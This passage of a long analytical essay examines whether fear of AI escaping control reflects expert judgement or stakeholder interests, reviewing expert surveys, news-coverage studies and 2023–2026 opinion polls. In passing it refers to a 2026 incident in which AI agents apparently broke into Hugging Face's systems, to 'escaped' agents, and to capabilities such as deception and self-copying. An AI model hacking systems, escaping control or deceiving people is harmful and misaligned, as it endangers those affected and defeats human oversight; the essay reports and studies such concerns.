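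To prevent this, AI Impacts wrote individually to about 20,000 authors in 2023, offered to pay them, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Grace concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to respond, but only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about these effects only a little, or hardly at all, gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample.

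Activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the 5% median. But technical evidence probably had little influence on it either, because the median did not change with how much thought people had given the subject. These researchers, some of whom could not remember ever having thought about it, gave the same median as everyone else.

AI Impacts has a stake of its own, since it has ties to the AI safety community and public concern makes its surveys more important. Grace says that funding for this work has been easy to find, which gives her little reason to please donors, and that much of the money goes to respondents. AI Impacts has also published a reanalysis of the 2023 data with its code, so sceptics can check the analysis themselves.

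### Safety researchers, academics and industry

Severin Field compared professional groups directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for four of the statements.

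| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, though industry staff were slightly more inclined to call the risks overstated. One would expect the opposite if working for a company made people exaggerate the risks. But Field's percentages and averages fit a sample with only about 14 people from industry and seven or eight safety researchers. With so few industry staff, chance could plausibly explain any difference from the academics' average smaller than roughly 0.7 points, and the difference on whether the risks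 are overstated was 0.3.

The industry category was also broad enough to include both a researcher at Anthropic and an engineer who improves a shop's product recommendations, whose employers have quite different stakes in public fear of AI.

The safety researchers differed from both other groups by far more than 0.7 points on whether the risks are overstated. Most of them had taken part in the same research fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey, so they may not be typical of people who work on AI safety.

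Field also asked how well respondents knew some ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, Omohundro's argument that systems with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Another idea was scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

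AI researchers who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, which is the reverse of what we would expect if people feared AI because they knew little about it. But the correlation was weak (–0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worried people may also seek out safety research, rather than becoming worried by reading it.

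Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. He tested a similar idea by randomly giving each respondent one of four passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. None of the passages changed opinions enough for him to rule out chance. This result does not support his explanation, but a few minutes' reading is a weak test because the arguments might take months to absorb.

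### Why an employer is a poor measure of interest

Even a large survey that recorded each person's employer exactly would not fully separate researchers' interests from their assessments of risk. University researchers can receive company grants, use company computers, and hope for company jobs for themselves or their students. Most of the policy experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned this kind of influence. Academics may also apply for funding from foundations that worry about extinction, which gives them a reason to sound worried.

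People also choose jobs that suit their opinions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers are very worried about AI, and 60 of those 100 take safety jobs, along with 20 of the other 900. Three quarters of the safety staff will then be very worried, compared with about 4% of everyone else, even if nobody changed their mind after taking a job. Finding out whether a job affects opinion would require surveying the same people before and after they took it.

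Selection also affects companies, because worry about AI leads some employees to resign and others to stay. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. As Smartmania notes, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and included disproportionately many safety staff, so they are not representative of ordinary employees.

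Company leaders and outside experts differ most clearly on the speed of progress. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises forecasts from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Leaders of frontier developers predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the median expert on the panel expected much slower progress. Predicting fast progress can attract investors, so this gap fits the explanation based on stakeholder interests. But the leaders also see models before anyone else does. Moreover, someone can expect AI to improve quickly without thinking it will escape control.

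Experts' trust in AI companies also seems to depend on where they work. In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 US-based AI experts who had written for or presented at AI conferences. About 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company staff may know more about their employers' precautions, or they may be biased in their employers' favour.

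Alexander is therefore right that researchers outside the companies are worried too, and the AI Impacts data are enough to refute the claim that only people who sell AI have this fear. His stronger claim, that outside researchers are *just as* worried, is plausible but unproven. Testing it properly would require random samples from Anthropic, OpenAI and the other frontier developers, each large enough to detect a moderate difference from academics.

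### How the question changes the answer

Responses to the three versions of AI Impacts' extinction question show how easily wording affects a stated probability. In 2023, the median was 5% both for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general and for the same outcome within the next 100 years. The median was 10% for the version about humans being unable to control advanced AI, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts randomly assigned the versions to different people, so no individual respondent was necessarily inconsistent. Naming a way for the disaster to happen may make it easier to imagine.

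Questions about timing produced an even larger difference. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform humans at every task by 2047, while the forecast for every occupation being fully automatable did not reach 50% until 2116. The questions are not identical, but it is hard to see why machines that could do every task better would need another 69 years to be able to do every job.

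Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking researchers for a probability of extinction is itself slanted towards alarm. The objection has some merit, since a person who has never considered the question may write 5% to mean "very unlikely" rather than a one-in-20 chance. AI Impacts discusses this possibility too. It randomly assigns respondents different versions of its questions, which can reveal some effects of wording but not an error that every version shares.

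Agree-or-disagree questions have similar problems. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements. These answers are consistent, because someone can think a danger deserves attention and still find the usual warnings excessive. But campaigners and sceptics could each quote the result that seems to put the experts on their side.

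### Where loss of control ranks

Researchers can avoid focusing on extinction by asking about many risks. In late 2025, the MIT AI Risk Initiative and MIT FutureTech asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers.

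According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, no risk dominated when the experts chose their top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks led narrowly, followed by centralised power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with a loss of consensus about reality.

The closest category to loss of control on MIT's list is AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. It was not among the five leading concerns or the five risks the panel considered most severe. Both groups did include dangerous capabilities, a category that covers skills such as deception and self-copying. A system could use these skills to escape control, but a criminal could also exploit them.

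The panel's experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. With practical safeguards, five remained above 10%, including dangerous capabilities. A catastrophe could mean $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths, so it is far more likely than extinction.

Dividing one danger into many categories can make the total look larger, which is a further reason for caution. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 – 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts' estimates do not imply a figure this high, and few of them would probably have given one if asked for the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030.

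### Hopeful experts and a worried public

Pew asked 5,410 American adults many of the same questions it asked its experts. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with 51% of the public. So the public has not simply adopted the experts' general outlook on AI. These questions covered AI as a whole, though, and many people may have been thinking about jobs or false information rather than machines escaping control.

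An expert can expect AI to help the country and also think it might end humanity. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

A newer poll found the same mixture. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Yet about 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and nearly four in ten wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Most thought the main risks came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society. The poll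 came soon after the incidents and the executives' warnings, so we can't tell from it which influenced the researchers more.

### Agreement is not measurement

A weather forecaster can check forecasts of a 10% chance of rain by counting how often it rained on those days, but nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way. Averaging many estimates cancels out individual errors only if people err in different directions, and AI researchers read many of the same papers and work with similar models. They could all be too worried, as the biologists at Asilomar were, or all be too calm.

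Specialists also differ greatly among themselves. Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun has put it below 1%, so at least one of them must be badly wrong. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI specialist gave AI about a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave it about 0.4%. Neither group has a record of predicting events like human extinction.

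Grace treats her results as rough estimates. She argues that people often assumed nobody working in AI worried about extinction, which would have given the public a strong reason to feel reassured. The survey shows that this assumption is false, even if the true risk is nowhere near 10%.

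## What studies of news coverage show

Most people hear about autonomous AI from the news rather than from surveys of AI researchers, so companies and campaigners who want to influence public concern usually need journalists to report what they say.

Stakeholders can influence news coverage by being the people reporters call for comment. They can also create events. For example, a chief executive who publishes an alarming essay gives editors something new to cover. Editors have no such news about software that has unfairly turned down loan applicants for years until someone investigates it. Stakeholders can also suggest how reporters should explain events. The same facts about the break-in at Hugging Face could support a story about disobedient machines, a careless company or weak computer security.

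Agenda-setting is the power of the news to make an issue seem important by covering it heavily. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea in a 1972 study of undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who ranked the issues of the 1968 election in much the same order as their prominence in the news. Framing means stressing some aspects of a subject over others, which suggests to the audience what the problem is and who should fix it. Anthis and colleagues describe "framing contests", in which professionals, users and journalists promote competing frames. They cite work that proposes four narratives in AI news: existential risk, a push to develop AI faster, immediate risks to society, and a balance of risks.

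A company that warns of extinction could benefit from agenda-setting even if journalists reject its framing, because when they mock the warnings they still keep extinction in the news.

Researchers measure news coverage through content analysis. They write rules for sorting texts into categories, apply the rules to a large sample and count the results. Language models now often do most of the sorting, after researchers check them against examples sorted by hand. The counts show what outlets published, but not why editors chose those stories, whether the stories were accurate, or whether readers became more afraid.

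### Whom reporters rely on

In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard examined eight months of AI stories in six mainstream British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, as Nielsen recalls in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, and most of these were chief executives or other senior managers. Industry sources outnumbered academics by nearly two to one and government sources by six to one.

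British reporters mostly passed on good news from these executives. The reporters presented AI as a solution to problems from cancer to coffee delivery and rarely asked whether it was the best one. Musk, who had been warning about AI since 2014, appeared in 12% of the articles, but that figure doesn't show how many were about his warnings.

Other studies also found positive coverage. Nielsen describes a Canadian study that found very few critical voices in established news media, and a review of 30 studies that found "largely positive evaluations" of AI. Many people in the technology industry had the opposite impression. The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton called the coverage "sensationalised crap", and others complained to Nielsen about an obsession with killer robots.

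A few people can also strongly influence coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study of 30 years of American and British news in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. It also cites a study of 3,098 articles from four outlets, in which one journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the articles. A company or a worried academic who persuaded a handful of such people could change much of what the public reads about AI.

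This reliance on company sources is a plausible way for stakeholder interests to shape public concern. Brennen noted that newsrooms had cut specialist science and technology reporting, and reporters without time to investigate will probably depend more on announcements. Their coverage would then follow what companies say, whether they are launching products or warning of danger. But in 2018 the same reliance made coverage enthusiastic, so it doesn't by itself produce fear. The British figures also predate ChatGPT, so they can't show who supplies the warnings in today's stories about extinction.

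### How often the news is about losing control

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched every New York Times article published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million in total. Over 8,000 paragraphs mentioned AI or robots, and three paid online workers read each one and marked its attitude and any specific hopes or fears. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by about two or three to one. The share of AI articles that expressed fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s.

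That fear was still rare. The workers marked only 231 mentions of it in 30 years of coverage. Some of those were probably mistakes, because Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of the three workers saw it. They tested this rule on another fear, military uses of AI. It caught every relevant paragraph they knew of, but about a fifth of the paragraphs it caught were irrelevant. Requiring all three workers to agree removed the errors but missed 82% of the relevant paragraphs, so the choice of rule can change a count several times over.

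OpenAI can't have caused most of this increase, since its founders announced it only in December 2015, and Anthropic did not exist yet. Scientists had helped put the subject in the news. AI coverage began to climb steeply in late 2009, after advances in machine learning and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. Horvitz, who works at Microsoft, had helped lead the Asilomar study, so he was partly measuring attention he had helped attract.

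Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, for *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that reported harms from AI and to classify the harms. An article could fall into several categories.

| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of articles reporting harms |
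|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election falsehoods | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Invasion of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to self-worth | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual images, advice on building weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

The existential category contains about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the 42,853 articles on AI that Allaham and colleagues collected. Economic harms appeared in about a quarter of the articles that reported harms. Many of those harms, such as future job losses, were also predictions, so the other five categories don't consist only of present harms.

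The figure for existential risk is approximate. Allaham and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that GPT-4o had put about 15% of the harms into a clearly wrong category. They reported only the six categories that the model classified accurately enough, which excluded failures of AI systems. A story about an agent that exceeded its authority without threatening humanity might therefore not appear in the table.

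The same researchers used different categories in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. Of the American articles that reported harms, 20% dealt with "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", which covers loss of control and dangerous capabilities but also chatbots with weak safeguards. The 20% is therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on the share of American coverage of AI's harms that concerned autonomous systems.

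On either count, loss of control received much less attention than AI's other harms up to October 2024. This counts against the distraction argument, although other harms might have received even more coverage without talk of extinction. The news also did not obviously exaggerate the place of loss of control among AI risks, since the closest category in the MIT survey of experts was not among the five leading concerns either.

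Outlets also fitted AI into existing political disputes. Worldwide, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones. In the United States, right-biased outlets wrote about AI "annihilat[ing] humankind" and about governments using it to "push a leftist agenda". Both sides covered discrimination, but right-biased outlets wrote about chatbots skewed against conservatives, while left-biased ones wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. A company trying to spread one message through all these outlets would have little control over how each presented it.

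### More warnings after ChatGPT

News coverage of AI began to focus more on danger soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before the release with the six months after it, using 5,846 articles about AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites. Their software identified the kind of situation each sentence described, such as a warning or a crime. The sites' combined AI coverage grew from about 132 articles a month to 842, and the proportion of articles containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Descriptions of someone giving a warning became about three times as common relative to other kinds of situation.

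Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 sentences about danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences before the release and about two thirds afterwards. Most of this increase came from particular uses of AI, such as fraud and abuse. Vague threats also roughly doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sentences. A reader who saw "AI risks" with no explanation could have taken it to mean anything from cheating in exams to extinction.

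The sites also devoted more of their coverage to experts and people in authority. This group included politicians as well as executives, so the increase doesn't show that companies were behind the warnings. In 18% of the warnings, the term for the speaker included "AI", as in "AI experts", but such terms don't identify the speakers' employers.

ChatGPT's release, a rise in fraud and a campaign to pause AI development all fell within these six months. The Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause in March 2023, when millions of people were trying chatbots for the first time. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language, and their figures can't separate its effect from the campaign's.

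The share of sentences in which the press described AI as knowing, believing or saying something fell from 3.2% to 2.3%. By this measure, the press did not increasingly describe AI as a thinking being, but the software would have missed subtler signs, such as calling a chatbot "she".

These studies differ in how much subscription news they include, so it would be a mistake to join them into one long trend. Fast and Horvitz used a newspaper that now charges its readers, while Ryazanov and colleagues excluded subscription sites. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls. Subscription newspapers may cover AI differently, and they matter here because one of them, the Wall Street Journal, put Coxon's resignation on its front page.

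### Did doomsday crowd out everything else?

In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) argues that after that resignation, ad-funded media spent much of a week in hysterics over an unsupported claim. He thinks reporters should have asked why American regulators no longer function, and complains that their stories generally left out words such as "corruption" and "deregulation". He accepts that criminals could use AI agents to do great harm, and that some of the researchers' alarm about automated hacking is genuine.

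Bode introduces Coxon as a 27-year-old who had worked at Anthropic for four months, though Coxon had also trained models at OpenAI. Much of Bode's argument is that software is not about to become conscious. That is a poor reason to call the coverage baseless, because the technical argument for loss of control doesn't require consciousness.

The coverage can also be defended as ordinary news. If a bank's risk officer resigned and said the bank was about to collapse, editors would report it before anyone could establish whether it was true. OpenAI also paused training for a second time in September, so reporters had an action to cover and not just statements. Some reporters, including those at the Associated Press, did question the companies' motives.

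Bode's evidence is six screenshots, which show that alarming stories existed but not how much space they took from other subjects. To test his claim, a researcher would need the number of stories on each subject before and during September, not only each subject's share. Suppose news sites normally publish 1,000 AI stories a week, 70 of them about AI escaping control. In an alarming week they publish 1,500, of which 570 are about escape. The share of escape stories rises from 7% to 38%, but other AI subjects still get 930 stories. If the sites had published only 1,000 stories that week, other subjects would have fallen to 430, and Bode would be right. The extra stories could also have displaced news unrelated to AI, so a full count would need to include that news too.

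A second count could help separate the interest account from the technical-risk account. Researchers could record whether each story about autonomous AI was prompted by an incident, a technical report, or a statement by an executive, employee or campaigner. They could then compare coverage after Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July with coverage after Coxon's resignation on 9 September. Much heavier coverage in September would suggest that editors respond more to what insiders say than to what AI agents do. Researchers would have to allow for the time it took to find out whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. GDELT, the public news database from which Allaham and colleagues drew their articles, could be a starting point for both counts.

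### What news outlets gain from alarm

Nielsen cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who connects what she calls the "AI panic" with the newsroom proverb "if it bleeds, it leads". She argues that journalists draw attention away from current problems by leading their stories with possible extinction. Outlets that depend on advertising have a reason to prefer stories that attract many clicks.

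But outlets also wanted readers before 2022, when AI coverage was positive according to most studies, so that motive can't by itself explain why the coverage changed. It could explain why editors emphasized warnings and incidents so heavily once there were some to report. Outlets can also profit from strong opinions without advertising. Bode, for example, opens his attack on the press by asking readers to take out a paid subscription.

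News organisations also have grievances against AI companies. The harms Allaham and colleagues found in news coverage included AI infringing the copyright of news articles and weakening journalism. A publisher that fears for its business may want to print bad news about AI, but that motive would apply equally to stories about copyright infringement, lost jobs and machines escaping control.

### Who pays the reporters

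The argument over journalists' interests turned to a specific case in late 2025, after NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

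Manifund's grant database entry *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* attributes 1% of Tarbell's money to the institute and 89% to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's past ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, give OpenAI a better reason for suspicion than the institute's small grant.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, says neither Tarbell nor its donors direct what fellows write, and people at several of the newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. Tarbell says it chooses applicants for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tani found that fellows had produced scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic. He still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation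 with a point of view. His employer, Semafor, briefly had a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

A funder can influence which topics get covered without dictating what reporters write, because paying someone to cover advanced AI full time will probably produce more stories about it. Tarbell has operated since 2022, but existential risk was still a small part of the news in 2024, so Tarbell's effect on total coverage was probably modest. It may have had more influence at the prominent outlets that took its fellows, such as Time and Bloomberg. The disputed NBC story wasn't about autonomous machines, so it could have made readers trust OpenAI less without making them more afraid of AI agents.

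Both sides are now spending more. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that Tarbell will make grants directly to newsrooms. The first grant went to an NPR podcast, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). OpenAI has also promised $10 million, half of it in credits for its own products, to a fellowship programme that helps local newsrooms use AI (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). OpenAI's money doesn't pay for coverage of AI, but a newsroom that relies on it may be reluctant to offend the company.

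Researchers could test whether such money affects the news by comparing Tarbell fellows' stories with those of staff reporters who cover AI for the same outlets. If the fellows wrote about loss of control far more often, the grants would probably be changing what gets covered, even if every story was accurate. They could also check whether newsrooms became less critical of OpenAI after taking its money.

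## What opinion polls show

Opinion polls can show whether people became more afraid, which counts of news stories can't, but only if a pollster asks the same question more than once. Our World in Data notes that comparable data on attitudes to AI over many years are rare, and many of the polls published in September 2026 have no earlier figure for comparison.

### Questions that pollsters repeated

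YouGov, a polling firm that interviews volunteers online, has asked Americans about extinction since 2023. In April of that year, it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). In November, the share was 43% (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs reports a round from late 2024, YouGov (2025) reports two from 2025, and YouGov (2026) reports one from around 1 April 2026. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compared liberals and conservatives with their counterparts in 2023.

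Other pollsters have repeated broader questions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives six years of answers on whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults in March for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and asked whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. It asked this again for a poll with the same title, released on 30 September (Quinnipiac University, 2026). For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed about 1,300 people in early spring and a similar number in summer, and 1,241 people took part both times.

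| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, before the July incidents | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April), 43% (November) | 36% | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 45% (April) | |
| The same, liberals | 42% | | | | 61% |
| The same, conservatives | 45% | | | | 44% |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% (June) | |
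| Quinnipiac University: more harm than good in daily life | | | 44% (April) | 55% (March) | 53% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: bad for the US over ten years | | | | 42% (spring), 39% (summer) | |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before Annenberg finished its summer interviews. The best-known warnings came between 9 and 12 September, when Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei published his essay.

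### What moved, and when

The biggest jump in Pew's series came between 2022 and 2023, when the share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 38% to 52%. Like the studies of news coverage, Pew's numbers can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the campaign for a pause.

In YouGov's polling, concern about human extinction from AI fell from 43% in November 2023 to 36% a year later, a drop too large to be easily explained by chance. Developers released more capable models throughout that year, so concern should have grown if it simply followed what AI could do. By April 2026, three months before the incidents, it had risen to 45%.

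Concern also rose early in Quinnipiac's polls. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%. In September, after both the incidents and the warnings, it was 53%, a difference well within the margin of error.

This is evidence against the view that either the incidents or the warnings transformed public opinion, but it is limited because Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and few people deal with Hugging Face. A nurse might become more afraid of escaped agents in August and still give the same answer about whether AI will make her daily life better or worse.

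In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between spring and summer. The people interviewed both times changed by about as much as the full samples did, but their expectations about AI's effect on the country barely moved. Nearly all of these interviews took place before 16 July, so opposition to data centres was growing before Americans heard about runaway AI agents.

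Worry appears to have grown in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll from 18–21 September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings. But by then the break-in had also been in the news for two months, including detailed reports in late August. The rise among liberals is even harder to date, because YouGov compares September 2026 with 2023.

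A pollster would have needed to ask the same question about loss of control in June, August and late September to separate the effect of the incidents from that of the warnings. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) might provide part of the answer. It uses a survey of 5,154 adults conducted between 5 July and 1 August. Some responded before Hugging Face's announcement and some after it, but all responded before the September warnings. If the later respondents were more worried but otherwise similar to the earlier ones, news of the break-in would be the most likely reason.

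### Machines, or the people who use them

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that, in a poll conducted on 16–18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

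Even after the most heavily publicised warnings about rogue AI, Americans were more afraid of other people misusing AI. That is a poor result for any company trying to make them fear machines, though Amodei and Altman have warned about misuse too. The result fits the news coverage somewhat better, since fraud and abuse accounted for much of the growth in alarming stories after ChatGPT's release. A third of adults is still a very large group, and respondents who had to choose one danger may have been nearly as worried about the other.

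People also worry much more about giving decisions to machines than about extinction. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 57% were very concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", and 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. Of the 15 possible effects of AI listed, only deepfakes worried more people than the decline of oversight. When asked whom they trusted more to decide on the use of deadly force, 53% chose American military leaders and 3% chose the military's AI systems.

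The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. One respondent, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, was most afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks that could run day and night. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*. If a pollster had asked him only whether he was worried about AI, his answer would not have shown whether he was thinking of job loss or killer robots.

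An October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about several dangers of AI separately. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The agents had hacked computer systems that summer, so the incidents may well have affected the first answer. But criminals also use AI to hack, and without an earlier poll we can't tell how many people would have given the same answer in June.

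Many of those who do expect extinction treat AI as a minor political issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken just before the incidents, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that highly. Some of them may feel powerless, as Theusch said he did. Others probably gave an opinion about extinction only because they were asked, and a belief that weak might change easily if a politician or a headline contradicted it.

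### Fear without trust

In a September Quinnipiac poll, only 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. This lack of trust suggests that AI executives did not persuade the public directly. Even if all of the 24% had become worried by listening to executives, most of the 73% who were concerned about human survival would have had to become concerned for some other reason.

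Executives could still have influenced these people through the news. Someone who would ignore an essay by Amodei may pay attention when a trusted newspaper covers the same subject on its front page, or when a senator repeats the warning in a speech. People may also believe a warning from someone they distrust if it sounds like a confession, just as a driver who doubts a car company's safety claims will probably believe the company when it recalls his car.

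Distrust of companies may also have added to public fear of AI. Gallup (2026) reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has declined, and that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47%. The two changes happened together, but that doesn't establish that either caused the other.

A pollster could test the simplest version of the interest account by checking whether people who trust AI executives are the most afraid of losing control of AI. If they are, the executives may be persuading them. If people who distrust the executives are more afraid, the executives' reputation probably frightens the public more than their arguments do.

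### Why liberals became more worried

In 2023, similar shares of Democrats (75%) and Republicans (78%) thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). On YouGov's question about AI and extinction that year, conservatives were slightly more concerned than liberals. By September 2026, the share of concerned liberals had risen by 19 points, while the share of concerned conservatives had fallen by one point.

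The political scientist John Zaller explained how such a split can develop in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Most people, he argued, have no settled view on most political subjects. They pick up arguments from politicians and commentators, and reject those that clash with their loyalties if they follow politics closely enough to notice. They answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind. The people who follow politics most closely tend to adopt the shared view when the leaders of both parties agree, and to move apart when the leaders disagree. People who pay little attention change less in response to such disagreement.

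Political leaders now disagree about AI. President Trump called the danger a hoax, and Senator Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that between 2023 and June 2026, general concern about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Concern did not change significantly among people nearer the centre of each party. This pattern is close to what Zaller would have predicted, because strong partisans usually follow politics more closely than moderates do.

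Concern in Pew's polls has stayed at 52% nationally since 2023 because a ten-point rise among Democrats offset a ten-point fall among Republicans. Similar offsetting shifts could explain the unchanged answers to Quinnipiac's harm-or-good question.

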